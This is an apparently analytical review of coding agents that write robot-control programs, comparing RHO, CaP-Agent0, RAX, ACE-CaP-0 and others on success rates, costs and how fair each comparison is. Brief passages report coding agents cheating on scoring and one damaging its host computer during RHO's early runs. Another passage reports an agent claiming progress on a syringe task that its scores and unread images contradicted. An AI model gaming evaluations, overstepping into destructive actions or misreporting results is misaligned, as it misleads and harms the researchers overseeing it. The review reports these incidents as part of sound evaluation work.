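CaP-Agent0 and OpenRUA revised their code during a task. *RHO* (Robotics Harness Optimization) instead does all its revising beforehand, using an evolutionary search, and then gives the robot a frozen program. Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, from Berkeley and AMD, developed it partly because they considered model calls during an attempt too slow for real robots.

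### The cost of calling a model during each attempt

In *RACaP*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) timed CaP-X on LIBERO-PRO's altered tasks. The median attempt took 845 seconds, about 14 minutes. An average attempt used 13 model calls and cost $0.68. Since only 13.3% of attempts succeeded, each success cost about $5 in model fees. The researchers stopped every attempt after 1,000 seconds or ten repairs, so some would otherwise have run longer. Attempts on Robosuite were faster and cheaper, with a median time of 82 seconds and an average cost of $0.11.

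A newer model does not necessarily help. In *WorldSketch* (2026), CaP-Agent0 ran with GPT-6.1 Sol and succeeded in 23 of 150 attempts on LIBERO-PRO, compared with about 30 expected from its published scores. One problem was an error in the documentation of CaP-X's joint-angle function, `solve_ik`. The function is described as bringing the robot's hand to a given point, but it actually brings the fingertips there and leaves the hand 10 cm short. In 126 attempts, the first program also allowed for the length of the fingers, so the allowance counted twice. An agent that starts afresh has to discover this in every attempt, whereas a program tested before deployment needs to be corrected only once.

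CaP-Agent0 succeeds less often without the extra model calls. Its success rate on Robosuite was 68.29% with up to six turns of eleven calls each. Elmaaroufi and colleagues report a 24% success rate when it can write only one program per attempt and receives no image descriptions.

### How the search works

RHO searches for a repository, a folder of program files that work together. For Robosuite, the starting repository contained unfinished routines for the tasks, a few shared functions, and a file that picks a routine based on the wording of the instruction.

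Each step of the search makes a modified copy, the child, of an earlier program, the parent. A coding agent, Codex with GPT-5.5 in the main run, makes the changes. It receives the parent's scores and a report on the parent's failures. It then has up to 150 turns in which it can edit any file, run the program in the simulator, read error messages and ask a vision-language model what changed in the scene. GEPA, the method RHO builds on, has a model rewrite a single piece of text, such as a prompt. In a robot program, a new way of measuring positions can break a check in another file, so an agent that can run the code and edit both files has an advantage.

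In early runs, coding agents cheated on the scoring and one damaged the host computer, so the researchers isolated the scoring from the editing. Their automatic checks found no serious cheating in the final Robosuite run.

The test of a child is stricter than the conditions under which the agent wrote it. The program runs once per trial, where a trial is one task with one starting layout, and no model can revise it. The simulator gives program R a score s(R, τ) between 0 and 1 in trial τ, with partial credit for progress. The software compares parent and child on a small batch B of trials, usually two, and accepts the child if

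Σ s(child, τ) > Σ s(parent, τ),

where both sums run over the trials in B. If the parent scores 0.3 and 0.8 and the child scores 0.9 and 0.4, the totals are 1.1 and 1.3. The software accepts the child even though it did worse in one trial.

Partial credit matters most at the start. The first child completed none of the 70 search trials, but its average score was 0.107. If only completed tasks had counted, most early comparisons would have been ties at zero, which the rule rejects.

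An accepted child then attempts all N validation trials. In the Robosuite run, these were the same 70 trials from which the software drew its batches, ten for each of seven tasks. The software keeps any program that has the best score on at least one trial, unless other programs it has kept do equally well on all of those trials. The programs it keeps form the frontier, F, from which it picks later parents. When the search ends, it deploys

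R* = argmax (1/N) Σ s(R, i),

which is the program R in F with the highest average score over the validation trials i = 1 to N.

The frontier preserves progress on difficult tasks. Suppose program A scores 1 on nine trials and 0 on the tenth, a hammer handover. Program B scores 0.5 on the handover and 0.2 on each of the other trials. Their averages are 0.90 and 0.23. A search that kept only the program with the best average would discard B, and with it the only progress on the handover. The frontier keeps B, so a later edit can build on it. However, the Robosuite run never merged two programs, so B's handover code could reach the final program only if later edits to B also improved it on the other tasks.

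Of the 200 programs and attempted edits in the run, one was the starting program, 86 were accepted children, and 77 were children that failed the comparison with their parent. Another 28 steps were skipped because the parent already had a perfect score on the batch, and eight failed for technical reasons. The deployed program came from step 134. Elmaaroufi and colleagues argue that a search following a single chain of edits would have missed it, since most branches led nowhere. They did not run such a search, so the frontier's benefit is plausible but unmeasured.

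### Results on Robosuite

The table shows successes in 100 attempts per task, and how long the frozen program took on average.

| Task | RHO | CaP-Agent0 | Seconds per RHO attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 98 | 97 | 131 |
| Stack cubes | 98 | 98 | 45 |
| Rebuild a stack | 54 | 89 | 107 |
| Fit a nut over a peg | 1 | 0 | 409 |
| Wipe a spill | 100 | 100 | 310 |
| Lift a pot with two arms | 53 | 74 | 168 |
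| Hand over a hammer | 86 | 20 | 154 |
| All tasks | 490 of 700 | 478 of 700 | 189 |

*RHO* presents its 70.0% as a new record, ahead of CaP-Agent0's 68.3%, but a difference of 12 successes is within sampling error. With a pooled success rate p of about 0.69 and 700 attempts for each system, the standard error of the difference is

√(2p(1 − p)/700) ≈ 0.025,

or 2.5 percentage points, while the observed difference is 1.7 points. Calculating the error separately for each task reduces it to about 1.5 points, which is still too large to establish a lead. The real gain is that the frozen program matches CaP-Agent0 overall without calling a language model to write code during the attempt.

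The program still calls CaP-X's neural networks for finding and grasping objects, including a vision-language model, Molmo. These calls take time, as do the simulation and the robot's movements. The average attempt took 189 seconds, whereas Fu and colleagues report roughly two minutes for CaP-Agent0. Stacking cubes took the frozen program 45 seconds and Gemini 3 Pro, with high-level functions and feedback, 114 seconds. The figures come from different computers, and nobody has timed RHO and CaP-Agent0 under the same conditions, so it is unclear how much time a frozen program saves.

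The totals are similar, but the results on individual tasks differ widely. RHO's program was far better than CaP-Agent0 at handing over the hammer but worse at rebuilding the stack and lifting the pot. Without the hammer task, CaP-Agent0 would lead by 76% to 67%. Like RHO's program, the programs that roboticists wrote for CaP-X were finished in advance. They succeeded 578 times in 700, beating RHO by 88 successes, 79 of them on the nut task.

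The search and the final test used the same tasks, but the search used ten starting layouts per task and the test added 90 others. Success was exactly 70% both on the 70 search trials and in the full test, so the program does not seem to have memorised layouts. In a separate run, a program developed on ordinary LIBERO tasks reached 45.0% on LIBERO-PRO.

### Grasping, cross-checking and retrying

With enough steps, every version of the search produced programs with the same basic parts: finding an object in the image, converting its position to three dimensions, planning a grasp with a fallback, and looking again to check the result. The best program differed mainly in how it handled errors. This sketch, with invented function names, combines its main rules for picking something up:

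```python
def pick(name):
    for attempt in range(max_tries):
        item = find_by_text(name)
        if item.score < min_score:
            item = find_by_pointing(name)
        for grasp in plan_grasps(item, attempt):
            if reachable(grasp) and reachable(lifted(grasp)):
                execute(grasp)
                break
        a, b = find_by_text(name), find_by_pointing(name)
        if agree(a, b) and is_lifted(a):
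            return True
    return False
```

If the first detection has a low score, the program tries a second method and can also switch to another camera. It rejects objects of an implausible size. Before moving, it checks that the arm can reach both the grasp and the lift position, so that the gripper doesn't close on something the arm cannot raise.

After the grasp, the program compares two independent detections. If they disagree, or the scene looks unchanged when it should have changed, it treats its observation as unreliable. When a check fails, the program makes a new plan rather than repeating the old one.

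Other rules deal with small measurement errors. An object's outline often includes a few pixels from its neighbour, so the program uses quantiles of the measured points, because stray pixels shift quantiles less than averages. The program also measures how the object sits in the gripper and adjusts the placement accordingly. Another correction shifts the target along the gripper's direction of approach, the kind of offset that misled CaP-Agent0 in *WorldSketch*.

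How a program uses the results of its checks matters more than how many checks it has. Among four programs Elmaaroufi and colleagues compared, the one with the most checks was the weakest. It reported its failures but did not try to correct them.

### The effects of the search, the model and the structure

The researchers tested whether the search was necessary by giving single coding agents one session with unlimited turns to solve all seven tasks. The agents had the same tools, and the test again allowed only one run of the finished program. GPT-5.5 reached 30.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 21.1%, Claude Opus 4.7 16.4% and the open model Qwen3.6-27B 13.4%. The agents tended to stop long before their programs were good.

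Elmaaroufi and colleagues conclude that evolution is necessary to close the gap. But the GPT-5.5 session cost $3.19, while the full search cost an estimated $2,821. The comparison shows that one session is not enough, but not that RHO's search is better than telling one agent to keep working until it has spent the same amount.

Other searches varied the structure of the program. A behaviour tree arranges conditions and actions in a branching order. A state machine, such as DeepMind's hand-written stacking program, has fixed states and rules for moving between them.

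| Structure | Model | Steps | Model fees | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several files | GPT-5.5 | 200 | $2,821 | 70.0% |
| Single file | GPT-5.5 | 250 | $1,665 | 63.9% |
| Behaviour tree | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 150 | $124 | 33.9% |
| Free choice | Qwen3.6-27B | – | Run locally | 35.0% |
| State machine | Qwen3.6-27B | 200 | Run locally | 18.1% |

Most of these rows are not comparable because they differ in both model and structure. The low score for behaviour trees could be due to Sonnet, since no full search used Sonnet without requiring them. The two GPT-5.5 searches are a better comparison, and their gap of 6.1 points is too large to be explained by chance in the final test. But each figure comes from a single search, and a repeat with the same settings might end several points higher or lower. The two Qwen searches suggest that requiring a state machine lowers the score, though these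 are also single searches. A further search with Claude Opus 4.7 reached 61.9%.

The more successful searches also used the simulator more. In the best one, the agents ran candidate programs 576 times and asked 166 times what had changed in the scene. In the state-machine search, they reset the simulator 57 times but ran a program only five times and never asked what had changed. Stronger models did most of the testing, so these runs don't show how much of the success came from testing and how much from the model.

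### The price of the search

The main search took 79.4 hours on a server with two high-end graphics cards. The $2,821 is an estimate from token counts and list prices, and it leaves out the cost of the models that judged the programs and described the scenes.

The cost estimate may also be far too high, because the paper's two token records show very different shares of cached input, which is text that the model has recently processed and can reuse. Providers charge much less for cached input. The estimate is based on a record of 625 million input tokens, 14% of them cached. The second record covers only the starting program and accepted children, and has 387 million input tokens, 97% of them cached. If 97% of the input were cached across the whole search, the cost would be about $500.

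Whether the search pays for itself depends on how often the program runs. Li, Zhang and colleagues measured a cost of $0.11 per Robosuite attempt for CaP-X, so $2,821 would cover about 25,000 attempts and $500 about 4,500. This comparison is rough because that version of CaP-X succeeded in only 25.7% of attempts, and CaP-Agent0's many calls may cost more. The search can also save skilled labour, such as the weeks spent on the hammer and nut programs for CaP-X, though RHO came close to the human result only with the hammer.

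### Frozen code with a model still making decisions

The search can also improve the harness of a language model that still controls the robot. Elmaaroufi and colleagues tested this with RAI, an open-source framework that connects language models to robots, on tabletop tasks in the O3DE simulator. GPT-5.1 chose each action by calling one of three tools: find objects, take a picture, or move to a point. Over ten steps, RHO could edit the model's instructions and the code inside the tools, but not the tools' names or inputs.

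On 21 easy tasks kept out of the search, the average score rose from 68.3% to 88.9%. On 21 hard ones, it rose from 23.5% to 44.3%, with 27% fewer tool calls and 20% less time. Most of these tasks gave partial credit, so the scores are not strictly success rates. Part of the gain came from correcting RAI's original instructions, which had reversed left and right. The researchers had noticed this mistake and kept it for the search to find.

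When RHO could edit only the instructions, scores on the hard tasks rose less, from 25.8% to 37.6%, and the tasks needed 16% more tool calls and 34% more time. The new instructions made the model look again between moves. When RHO could also edit the tools, it put some of this work into ordinary code. The object finder tried alternative names, such as "tomato" when "tomatoes" found nothing, and rejected detections of the wrong colour. The scores for grouping objects by type rose from 0% to 37.5%. For building towers, editing only the instructions worked better, raising the score from 5.6% to 44.4%, while the version with edited tools stayed at 16.7%.

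RACaP uses a similar division of labour. Before deployment, a coding agent develops six functions, such as `pickplace` and `push`. During an attempt, a language model chooses which function to call and with what settings, but cannot change the code. In one attempt to put a bowl on a plate, the bowl first landed 19.5 cm from the centre. The model adjusted the next two placements, reducing the error to 6.3 and then 3.2 cm, and finished with a small push. *CaPtain* (2026) therefore lists RACaP with CaP-Agent0 among systems that call a frontier model while the robot acts.

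Freezing only the code still saved time and money. On LIBERO-PRO, the median RACaP attempt took 380 seconds, less than half as long as CaP-X's, and the average cost per attempt fell to $0.24. RACaP also succeeded more often, so each success cost about $0.53 instead of $5. Its functions did not work as well on Robosuite, which has different robots and controls. There, RACaP succeeded in six of 35 attempts and CaP-X in nine. After further development on Robosuite, RACaP reached 11. Li, Zhang and colleagues also trained a small local model to imitate the larger model's decisions, which cut the time per decision from 9.9 to 0.75 seconds.

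## Programs for control problems where the state is known

When researchers give a program exact state from the simulator, the test measures only its control logic. If the program also has to perceive the state, a success rate alone does not show whether failures came from perception or control logic.

### One program for every version of a task

In *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems*, Merler, Li and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in 28 simulated environments. In task and motion planning, a choice between a few options, such as which object to move first, determines which movements are possible afterwards. In StickButton, for example, a robot in a two-dimensional world presses buttons with a stick. If the stick lies against a wall, the robot cannot grasp it from below. It can grasp the stick from the side, but then it cannot reach the highest buttons. To reach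 those, it has to pull the stick away from the wall, let go, and grasp it again from below. The layout changes from one instance to the next, so no fixed sequence of movements works every time.

A coding agent had to write one program for each environment. It received a description of the task, a Python interpreter with two mathematics libraries, and functions for starting a new instance, taking an action and viewing the result. It could not read the simulator's source code or use the internet, and it could spend up to $20 on model calls. Merler and colleagues then froze the program and ran it on 100 new instances, with a limit of 60 seconds each. They repeated the whole process five times per environment.

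The agents used the simulator to run experiments. In StickButton, Claude Opus 5 generated many layouts and used the ones with a stick against the wall or a very high button as test cases. In Shelf, where an arm puts cubes on a shelf, the state gave the positions of the cubes but not of the robot's hand. In one run, Opus had the arm hold a cube in various poses and used the cube's positions to fit six numbers that describe the arm's mount and grip. This reduced the typical error in predicting the cube's position from 38.9 mm to 1.8 mm. The program used the fitted model of the arm to calculate joint angles.

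### Comparison with engineered planners

Sixteen of the environments came with planners, which search for a sequence of steps and sample possible grasps and positions. They use action descriptions that engineers wrote for each task. The planners succeeded in 47% of instances in these environments. The agents' programs succeeded in 56% with GPT-5.6 Sol, 82% with Opus 5 and 95% with GPT-6 Astra.

The programs were also faster. On problems where the number of objects varied, the planners computed for an average of 29 seconds per instance, compared with 2.1 seconds for Opus's programs and 0.5 for Astra's. With more objects, the planners took longer and solved fewer instances, while the programs stayed fast. A program can use what all instances have in common, whereas a planner starts its search from scratch each time. For example, some programs first work out which obstacles block the route and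 then plan how to move only those.

These times exclude the time spent developing the programs. The 60-second limit also affects a method that averages 29 seconds much more than a faster one, so the planners might solve more instances with more time.

The agents' own experiments seem to have helped a great deal. In LLMGenPlan, an earlier method, a model writes a program and receives a fixed kind of error report, but cannot run its own tests. LLMGenPlan averaged 28% over all 28 environments when it used Opus 5 with the same $20 budget and had access to the simulator's source code. Opus 5 averaged 74% as a coding agent without the source code. LLMGenPlan ran with the model's extended reasoning switched off, which may explain part of the gap.

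### Where the programs fail

Even with the exact state, programs often failed at tasks with difficult physics. Astra's programs succeeded in only 3% of instances of a three-dimensional sweeping task and 14% of instances of a task that involved scooping and pouring. Opus's programs succeeded in 0% and 9%, respectively.

Other programs relied on a pattern that did not always hold. In a cube-sorting task, Astra's programs chose each cube's bin by the cube's position in the list of objects. This rule worked with four cubes but failed every time with twenty. When the agent could read the source code, which showed the correct bin for each cube, average success rose from 43% to 95%.

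Results also varied between runs. Opus's five programs for Shelf ranged from 0% to 100%, and the worst never identified the shelf the cubes belonged on. In another environment, Blocked, the robot can fetch a nearby block surrounded by obstacles. In most instances, it can instead fetch an unobstructed block from a distant table. Opus's programs often kept trying to reach the nearby block and succeeded in 38% of instances, compared with 74% for the planner. One of Sol's programs improved from 15% to 56% when the agent added a rule to try the distant block after a failure.

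### How Code to Control separates structure from numbers

A program that plans a route can spend a second or more on a decision, but one that keeps a robot running has to act many times a second. Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, had a language model write the structure of such a controller and a separate search find its numbers. For simulated robots, the controller computes

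a = clip(W φ(o, t)),

where o is the current observation, t is the time step, φ is a list of terms that the model writes, and W is a table of weights. The result a is a command for each motor, and clip keeps it within the motor's limits. For HalfCheetah, a flat, two-legged running robot, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 14 terms. These are three of them:

```python
tanh(body_angle / 0.3)
tanh(forward_speed)
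sin(0.3 * t)          # a rhythm for the legs
```

The robot has six motors, so W contains 84 weights. The search changes the weights at random, runs the robot, and uses the rewards to decide which changes to keep. It does this for several lists of terms and keeps the best controller. A reader can tell what each term measures, but the movement depends on the 84 weights, so this controller is only partly readable.

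For games with a few possible actions, the model writes the whole program, including the numbers, and revises it after each attempt. In simplified form, this is its program for the video game Pong:

```python
target = ball.y + 5 * ball.dy
if paddle.y < target - 4: return "down"
if paddle.y > target + 4: return "up"
return "noop"
```

An earlier version aimed at the ball's current position, so the paddle kept arriving late. The model changed the target to where the ball would be five steps later and reduced the tolerance from 8 to 4 pixels. The score rose from −8 to +18.

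Ahmed and colleagues compared these programs with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on six Atari games. The programs scored higher on all six when PPO had trained for 100,000 steps. After 20 million steps, PPO led on three, including Pong, for which the program had needed 25,312 steps. That program took 11 microseconds to choose an action, against 77 for PPO's network. However, each score is the best single episode of a run, so it is weak evidence of how reliably a program plays.

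Keeping the numbers separate also makes a program easier to adapt. In Flappy Bird, where a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes, the programs worked unchanged with stronger gravity or narrower gaps. In several cases where the programs failed, searching for new numbers restored full play without another model call. The search could not fix reversed gravity, which required different logic.

The results for simulated robots are less conclusive. The HalfCheetah controller ran 213 metres in 1,000 steps, but the humanoid earned most of its reward by staying upright and ended up 0.44 metres behind its starting point. Ahmed and colleagues compared these controllers with planners and with published results for reinforcement learning from a fixed dataset. They did not train a policy with reinforcement learning in the same simulator, so the results do not show whether the controllers could match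 such a policy.

### Was the Push-T baseline fair?

In Push-T, a robot has to push a T-shaped block onto a matching outline while touching the block at only one point. The task is a common test for Diffusion Policy, a type of end-to-end policy that learns from demonstrations. Xie, Chen and Goldberg (2026), in *Revisiting the "Push-T" Robot Manipulation Task with Agentic Robotics*, asked Claude Code, running Fable 5, to solve the task with a program instead.

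The first program receives five numbers: two for the pusher's position, two for the block's position and one for the block's angle. A push through the block's centre of mass mainly moves the block, while a push to one side also turns it. The program picks the contact point that should best reduce the largest error, pushes briefly, backs away and plans again. A second version estimates the positions and angle from images by separating the colours and fitting the block's outline.

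| Controller | Input | Success | Mean steps | Mean share of target covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program | Exact state | 100% | 120 | 96.8% |
| Second program | Images | 97.2% | 170 | 94.2% |
| Diffusion Policy | Images and pusher position | 62.5% | 224 | 87.4% |

The first program's 100% is not directly comparable with the network's 62.5%, because only the program received the block's exact position. The second program's 97.2% is a closer comparison, but it still favours the program, which relied on the simulator's known colours. The agent could also test and revise its code in the simulator used for the evaluation, whereas the network was a publicly released version trained on 200 human demonstrations, and the researchers did not train it further. An attempt counted as a success only if the block covered at least 95% of the target, and the network often fell just short of this.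 The 97.2% is also inconsistent with the stated 200 attempts, because it would mean 194.4 successes.

A fairer test would train the network in the same simulator, with success as the reward. The first program could also be compared with a Diffusion Policy that receives exact state. Training one would have taken little compute, since *Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies* (2026) reports doing so for Push-T in 4 hours and 20 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. The agent's work on Push-T and its extensions took about 221 hours and cost $1,500 to $2,000.

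One of these extensions provides a better baseline. Xie, Chen and Goldberg replaced the T with each of the 26 letters and lowered the threshold to 90%. They also had the agent adapt a classical pushing algorithm to the task. With exact state, the classical method succeeded in 90.2% of attempts at first, and in 97.2% after the agent improved the code around it. The agent's own controller reached 99.4% with less than half as many pushes. Its success rate was therefore only about two percentage points higher than that of a method with the same information and some tuning.

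### Comparison with reinforcement learning

*ControlHarbor* (Wei, Ali and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents one hour to write a controller in a single Python file, without neural networks. In one set of tasks, the program had to make a simulated robot travel a minimum distance and earn at least 90% of the reward of a policy trained with reinforcement learning. The agents succeeded in one of nine sessions with a one-legged hopper, three of nine with a two-legged walker and three of nine with a humanoid. The best humanoid program earned a reward of 6,315, compared with 5,579 for a network trained for 1.8 million steps. All the successful humanoid programs used textbook methods, such as SIMBICON, a walking controller from 2007 that switches between a few target poses.

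Many of the failed programs had looked successful to the agent. It could check its work with the official evaluator on only five starting conditions, while the final test used 40 others. If a program passes all n tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

at 95% confidence. This is 45% for five tests and 7% for 40. In 42 of the 115 failed sessions, the program had passed on the five visible starting conditions.

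Programs written only for speed were fragile. With all three successful humanoid programs, the robot fell when its motors were 20% weaker. On the hopper and walker, most of the successful programs multiplied measurements by weights found through search, much like the programs in Code to Control, and failed under almost every change.

When the task also required robustness, two of nine sessions each produced a humanoid program that passed every test. The original network also passed, but only because Wei and colleagues had chosen changes it could tolerate. A network trained with domain randomisation was too slow to pass. With 20% weaker motors, the two programs still walked in at least 94% of attempts, compared with 62.5% for the original network.

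Reinforcement learning did better than the programs when the humanoid was pushed hard. With pushes of 100 newtons, a network trained with pushes, noise and delays succeeded in 95% of attempts, while the best program succeeded in 67.5%. Each network was trained only once, so another training run might produce a better or worse one.

Programs can need far less practice than reinforcement learning, but the advantage depends on the task. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra read the simulator's code and then write programs for 16 games and control tasks. In DoorKey, where a character must find a key and open a door, GPT-6 Astra reached the target success rate after 1,789 steps of practice, while the reinforcement learning algorithm DreamerV3 needed 400,000. For a two-legged walker, GPT-6 Astra needed about 530,000 steps and PPO, another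 reinforcement learning algorithm, needed 633,000. DreamerV3 eventually earned a higher reward on the walker than either.

Reinforcement learning also did better when both methods learned robot movement from fixed datasets. The programs averaged 59.9 points on walking and running tasks, against 80.6 for the best reinforcement learning method. On tasks with a robot hand, they averaged 17.4, while simple imitation of the recorded actions scored 34.8.

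Access to the simulator's code mattered less than the paper's title suggests. Without it, the agent did worse on eight of the 16 tasks, equally well on five and better on three.

Counts of practice steps leave out the time the language model spends writing code. NetEase's *让AI写代码解决机器人干活难题，结果比强化学习训练还快80倍* (2026), a Chinese news report on the benchmark EmbodiedSWE-Bench, compares language models with reinforcement learning given equal time. With four hours for each of 28 difficult simulated tasks, such as assembling a table, GPT-6 Astra solved 82%, while the best reinforcement learning set-up scored 6%. The language model has a large advantage when time is short, but four hours may be far too little for reinforcement learning on such tasks.

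### What exact state hides

With exact state, a program does not have to find an object, tell it apart from similar ones or guess its position when something blocks the view. These tasks are harder with some images than with others. In the alphabet version of Push-T, switching from exact state to images lowered success from 99.4% to 99.2% in the flat simulator, where every object has a plain, known colour. With a simulated robot arm, success fell from 99.2% to 89.8%, and the average attempt took 668 steps instead of 477. The image tests with the arm also used random target positions, which may explain part of the drop.

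Real sensors also add noise and delay. Wei and colleagues included both in one humanoid test, which the agents passed in three of nine sessions. The original network, trained without noise or delay, succeeded in only 5% of attempts.

A program can also depend on the exact format of its input. In four of Zhang and colleagues' grid worlds, the character saw an area of seven by seven squares. When the researchers reduced this to five by five, the programs' success rates fell from 100% to 1% or less. The agent then revised each program once, without further practice, and success rates returned to at least 98%.

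Exact numbers can mislead the agent that writes the program. NetEase describes an agent that had to draw liquid into a syringe and relied on values the simulator printed. The agent reported that the syringe had drawn up 57% of the liquid, but its submissions scored zero. In one run, the program kept running after the syringe had fallen to the floor. The agent had produced four images of the scene but hadn't looked at any of them.

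## Programs developed by trial and error in RAX and on real robot arms

A program for a real robot needs perception code that works with the robot's own cameras. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents*, had coding agents develop such programs through practice in simulation and on real robots. Their framework, RAX, trains no neural network, and in all but one set of tests the agents had no recorded robot actions to copy.

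### From exploration to a frozen program

A RAX agent starts a simulated task with a written description, usually some images of the finished task, and a limited number of exploration episodes, each an attempt in a new training scene. The agent receives colour and depth images and has tools for moving the robot and, on some robots, for planning paths around obstacles. It has no ready-made function for grasping an object.

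The agent first controls the robot directly, choosing one movement at a time until it completes the task. While doing this, it can ask the simulator whether it has succeeded. It then turns what worked into a program whose steps check their own results, and runs this program in later episodes. When the program gets stuck, the agent steps in and fixes the code. It also keeps notes on what worked and what failed.

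Once the program seems ready, the agent freezes a copy, and RAX runs it alone in a fresh training scene. This rehearsal uses up one episode. The agent can revise the program and rehearse again, but it can submit only a program that has finished a rehearsal without an error. The submitted program then runs in unseen test scenes without the agent. Its code stays fixed, though it may still call a vision-language model, for example to point out the slots of a toaster.

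### Success and the amount of exploration

Huang and colleagues tested how much exploration matters on seven tasks from RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot. The table gives percentage scores for six of them by number of exploration episodes. The last column shows the best competing system on each task.

| Task | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | Best other system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
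| Plug in a charger | 26.0 | 94.0 | – | – | – | 30.7 |
| Swap blocks | 34.0 | 74.0 | 100.0 | – | – | 38.7 |
| Pour as instructed | 94.4 | 100.0 | – | – | – | 10.1 |
| Make toast, varied scenes | – | – | 2.5 | 31.7 | 47.2 | 38.0 |
| Sweep blocks, varied scenes | – | – | 53.3 | 68.3 | 71.7 | 8.0 |
| Hang mugs, varied scenes | – | – | 36.9 | 33.3 | 39.2 | 20.2 |

With four more episodes, the charger program went from usually failing to almost always working. The mug program hardly improved with four times as much exploration. Its success rate may be lower than the table suggests, because this task gives 15 or 40 points for partial progress. A program that always got partway but never finished could score 40.

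More exploration does not guarantee a better program. On a two-handed assembly task from another benchmark, success was 0% with a budget of 8 episodes, 96% with 16 and 72% with 32. Each budget had its own session, which started from scratch, and sessions can turn out very differently.

Over all seven RoboDojo tasks, RAX averaged 78.3% at its largest budgets, compared with 24.9% for the best learned policy. The comparison favours RAX in some ways, because its programs received depth measurements that the benchmark does not normally provide and its agents could read the scoring rules. Without the depth measurements, the mug score after 16 episodes was 13.9% instead of 36.9%.

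### How much time the program saves

In the toast task, the agent's first success took 17 minutes of computing, not counting the time the robot spent moving. Once the program took over, the computing time fell to about 6 seconds.

The saving was similar on a real arm that had to open an air fryer, put a banana inside and close it. The agent's first success took 72 minutes of thinking and exploring and 2.9 minutes of robot time. A later run of the program took 18 seconds of computing and 2.5 minutes of robot time. Robot time fell only slightly, so almost all of the saving came from not waiting for the agent.

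The air fryer program was less reliable than these times suggest. Huang and colleagues describe four of its nine runs as clean successes without help. In one of the others, the arm's elbow hit a camera. Developing programs this way can also be expensive. Model fees for all the experiments in the paper exceeded $100,000.

### ACE-CaP-0: 240 trials on two real arms

*ACE-CaP-0* (ACE-CaP Team, 2026) provides a better measure of how reliable such programs can be on hardware. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote programs for two real arms with three cameras. During development, a person could reset the scene at most ten times per task for the agent's own trials. Attempts that needed no human reset did not count toward this limit, nor did resets for demonstrations.

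The researchers then froze each program and ran it 30 times. Across eight tasks, the programs succeeded in 221 of 240 trials (92.1%). Packing bread had the fewest successes, with 25, while plugging in a charger worked every time. Average execution times ranged from about one minute for turning a parcel to 2.3 minutes for packing shoes. Even for a program that succeeded in all 30 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence.

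### What helped with the charger

The team used the charger task to compare six ways of developing a program. In a robot demonstration, a person guided the arms through the task by hand while the system recorded video and arm positions. Agents given demonstrations or videos could also get written advice.

| Help for the agent | Simulation | Success | Hours | Output tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
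| Written advice on request | None | 60.0% | 5.9 | 0.86 |
| Videos of human hands on request | None | 73.3% | 3.8 | 0.75 |
| Robot demonstrations on request | None | 86.7% | 3.7 | 0.73 |
| Robot demonstrations at the start | None | 53.3% | 7.2 | 1.16 |
| Robot demonstrations at the start | All refinement, then transfer | 0.0% | 3.5 | 1.86 |
| Robot demonstrations on request | Whenever the agent wanted it | 100.0% | 2.6 | 1.09 |

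An agent can use the arm positions from a robot demonstration in its code, but it has to work out the equivalent robot movements from a video of human hands. The team attributes the benefit of waiting to the agent being able to request help with the problem it currently faces.

However, each row comes from a single development run, so the 30 trials measure how reliable one finished program is, not whether the same method would produce an equally good program again. The planning tests by Merler and colleagues showed that results can vary widely between such repeats. The gap between 86.7% and 100% is only four trials, which could be chance even for these two programs. The table therefore offers plausible ideas but can't be used to rank the methods.

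Before the test that gave the 0% result, the agent refined its program over ten rounds of simulation but had no chance to correct it on the robot. It also received its demonstrations at the start, an approach that had gone badly without simulation too. The result therefore doesn't show that starting in simulation fails in general.

### PyRUA-REAL: long development and an unsolved task

Other real tasks took much longer. Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *PyRUA-REAL*, gave agents eight tasks to do with two real arms, but no camera calibration or task-specific controllers. One agent chose the experiments, and another wrote and tested the code. They first succeeded at collecting blocks in a bowl after about 1.5 hours, and at Push-T after 45 hours.

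For seven of the eight tasks, the agents found programs that could run without them. After ten days, they still had no such program for the eighth, inserting an Ethernet plug. The scripted version failed all four recorded attempts. After about 15 more hours of exploration, a version in which GPT-6 Astra made decisions between programmed movements succeeded in 10 of 17 attempts.

*PyRUA-REAL* reports an average success rate of 91.1% for attempts from throughout development, including many versions of each program, rather than for a frozen program. This figure therefore measures something different from the 92.1% in *ACE-CaP-0*.

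The charger's 2.6 hours also can't be compared fairly with the Ethernet plug's ten days, because the plugs differed and the charger agent could request demonstrations. But RAX had a similar difficulty with tight fits. Its agent inserted metal pegs into holes with 0.1 mm of clearance on a real arm, but only under supervision, and it never ran an unattended program for the task. These systems still depended most on an agent's judgment during very precise insertions.

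When a program did work, further practice often improved it. The typical time to stack five blocks and take them down again fell from 285 to 156 seconds, and success rose from 88.7% to 98.7% between two later stages of development. An agent that wrote code during the attempt took 13.7 minutes to do the same job, and spent 10.6 of those minutes thinking.

When a third agent had to approve each program before it ran, the typical wait between a result and the next physical trial rose from 3.4 minutes to 16.9.

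### Embodied Turing Machines: one library and no model

The programs in RAX and PyRUA-REAL can call neural networks to recognise objects. In *Embodied Turing Machines*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) removed even these networks. Claude Opus 5.5 agents wrote a shared library for all 42 RoboDojo tasks. At test time, ordinary code makes every decision from colour images, the robot's joint positions and the instruction.

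The code finds an object by comparing the image with the known colour of the table, then works out where the object touches the table. If the camera is at point c and a pixel lies in direction d, the corresponding point on a table of height z₀ is

p = c + λd, with λ = (z₀ − c_z) / d_z,

where c_z and d_z are the vertical parts of c and d. The program then tries the object's known 3D shape at different positions and angles near p and keeps the best match.

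It stores the results in variables, which makes some tasks much easier. In one task, the robot covers three coloured cubes with cups and then uncovers them in a given order. The program looks up which colour is under which cup. It succeeded on 89.9% of memory tasks like this one and on 70.2% of attempts overall. The best competing entry on the leaderboard that Hu and colleagues used had an overall success rate of 31.4%.

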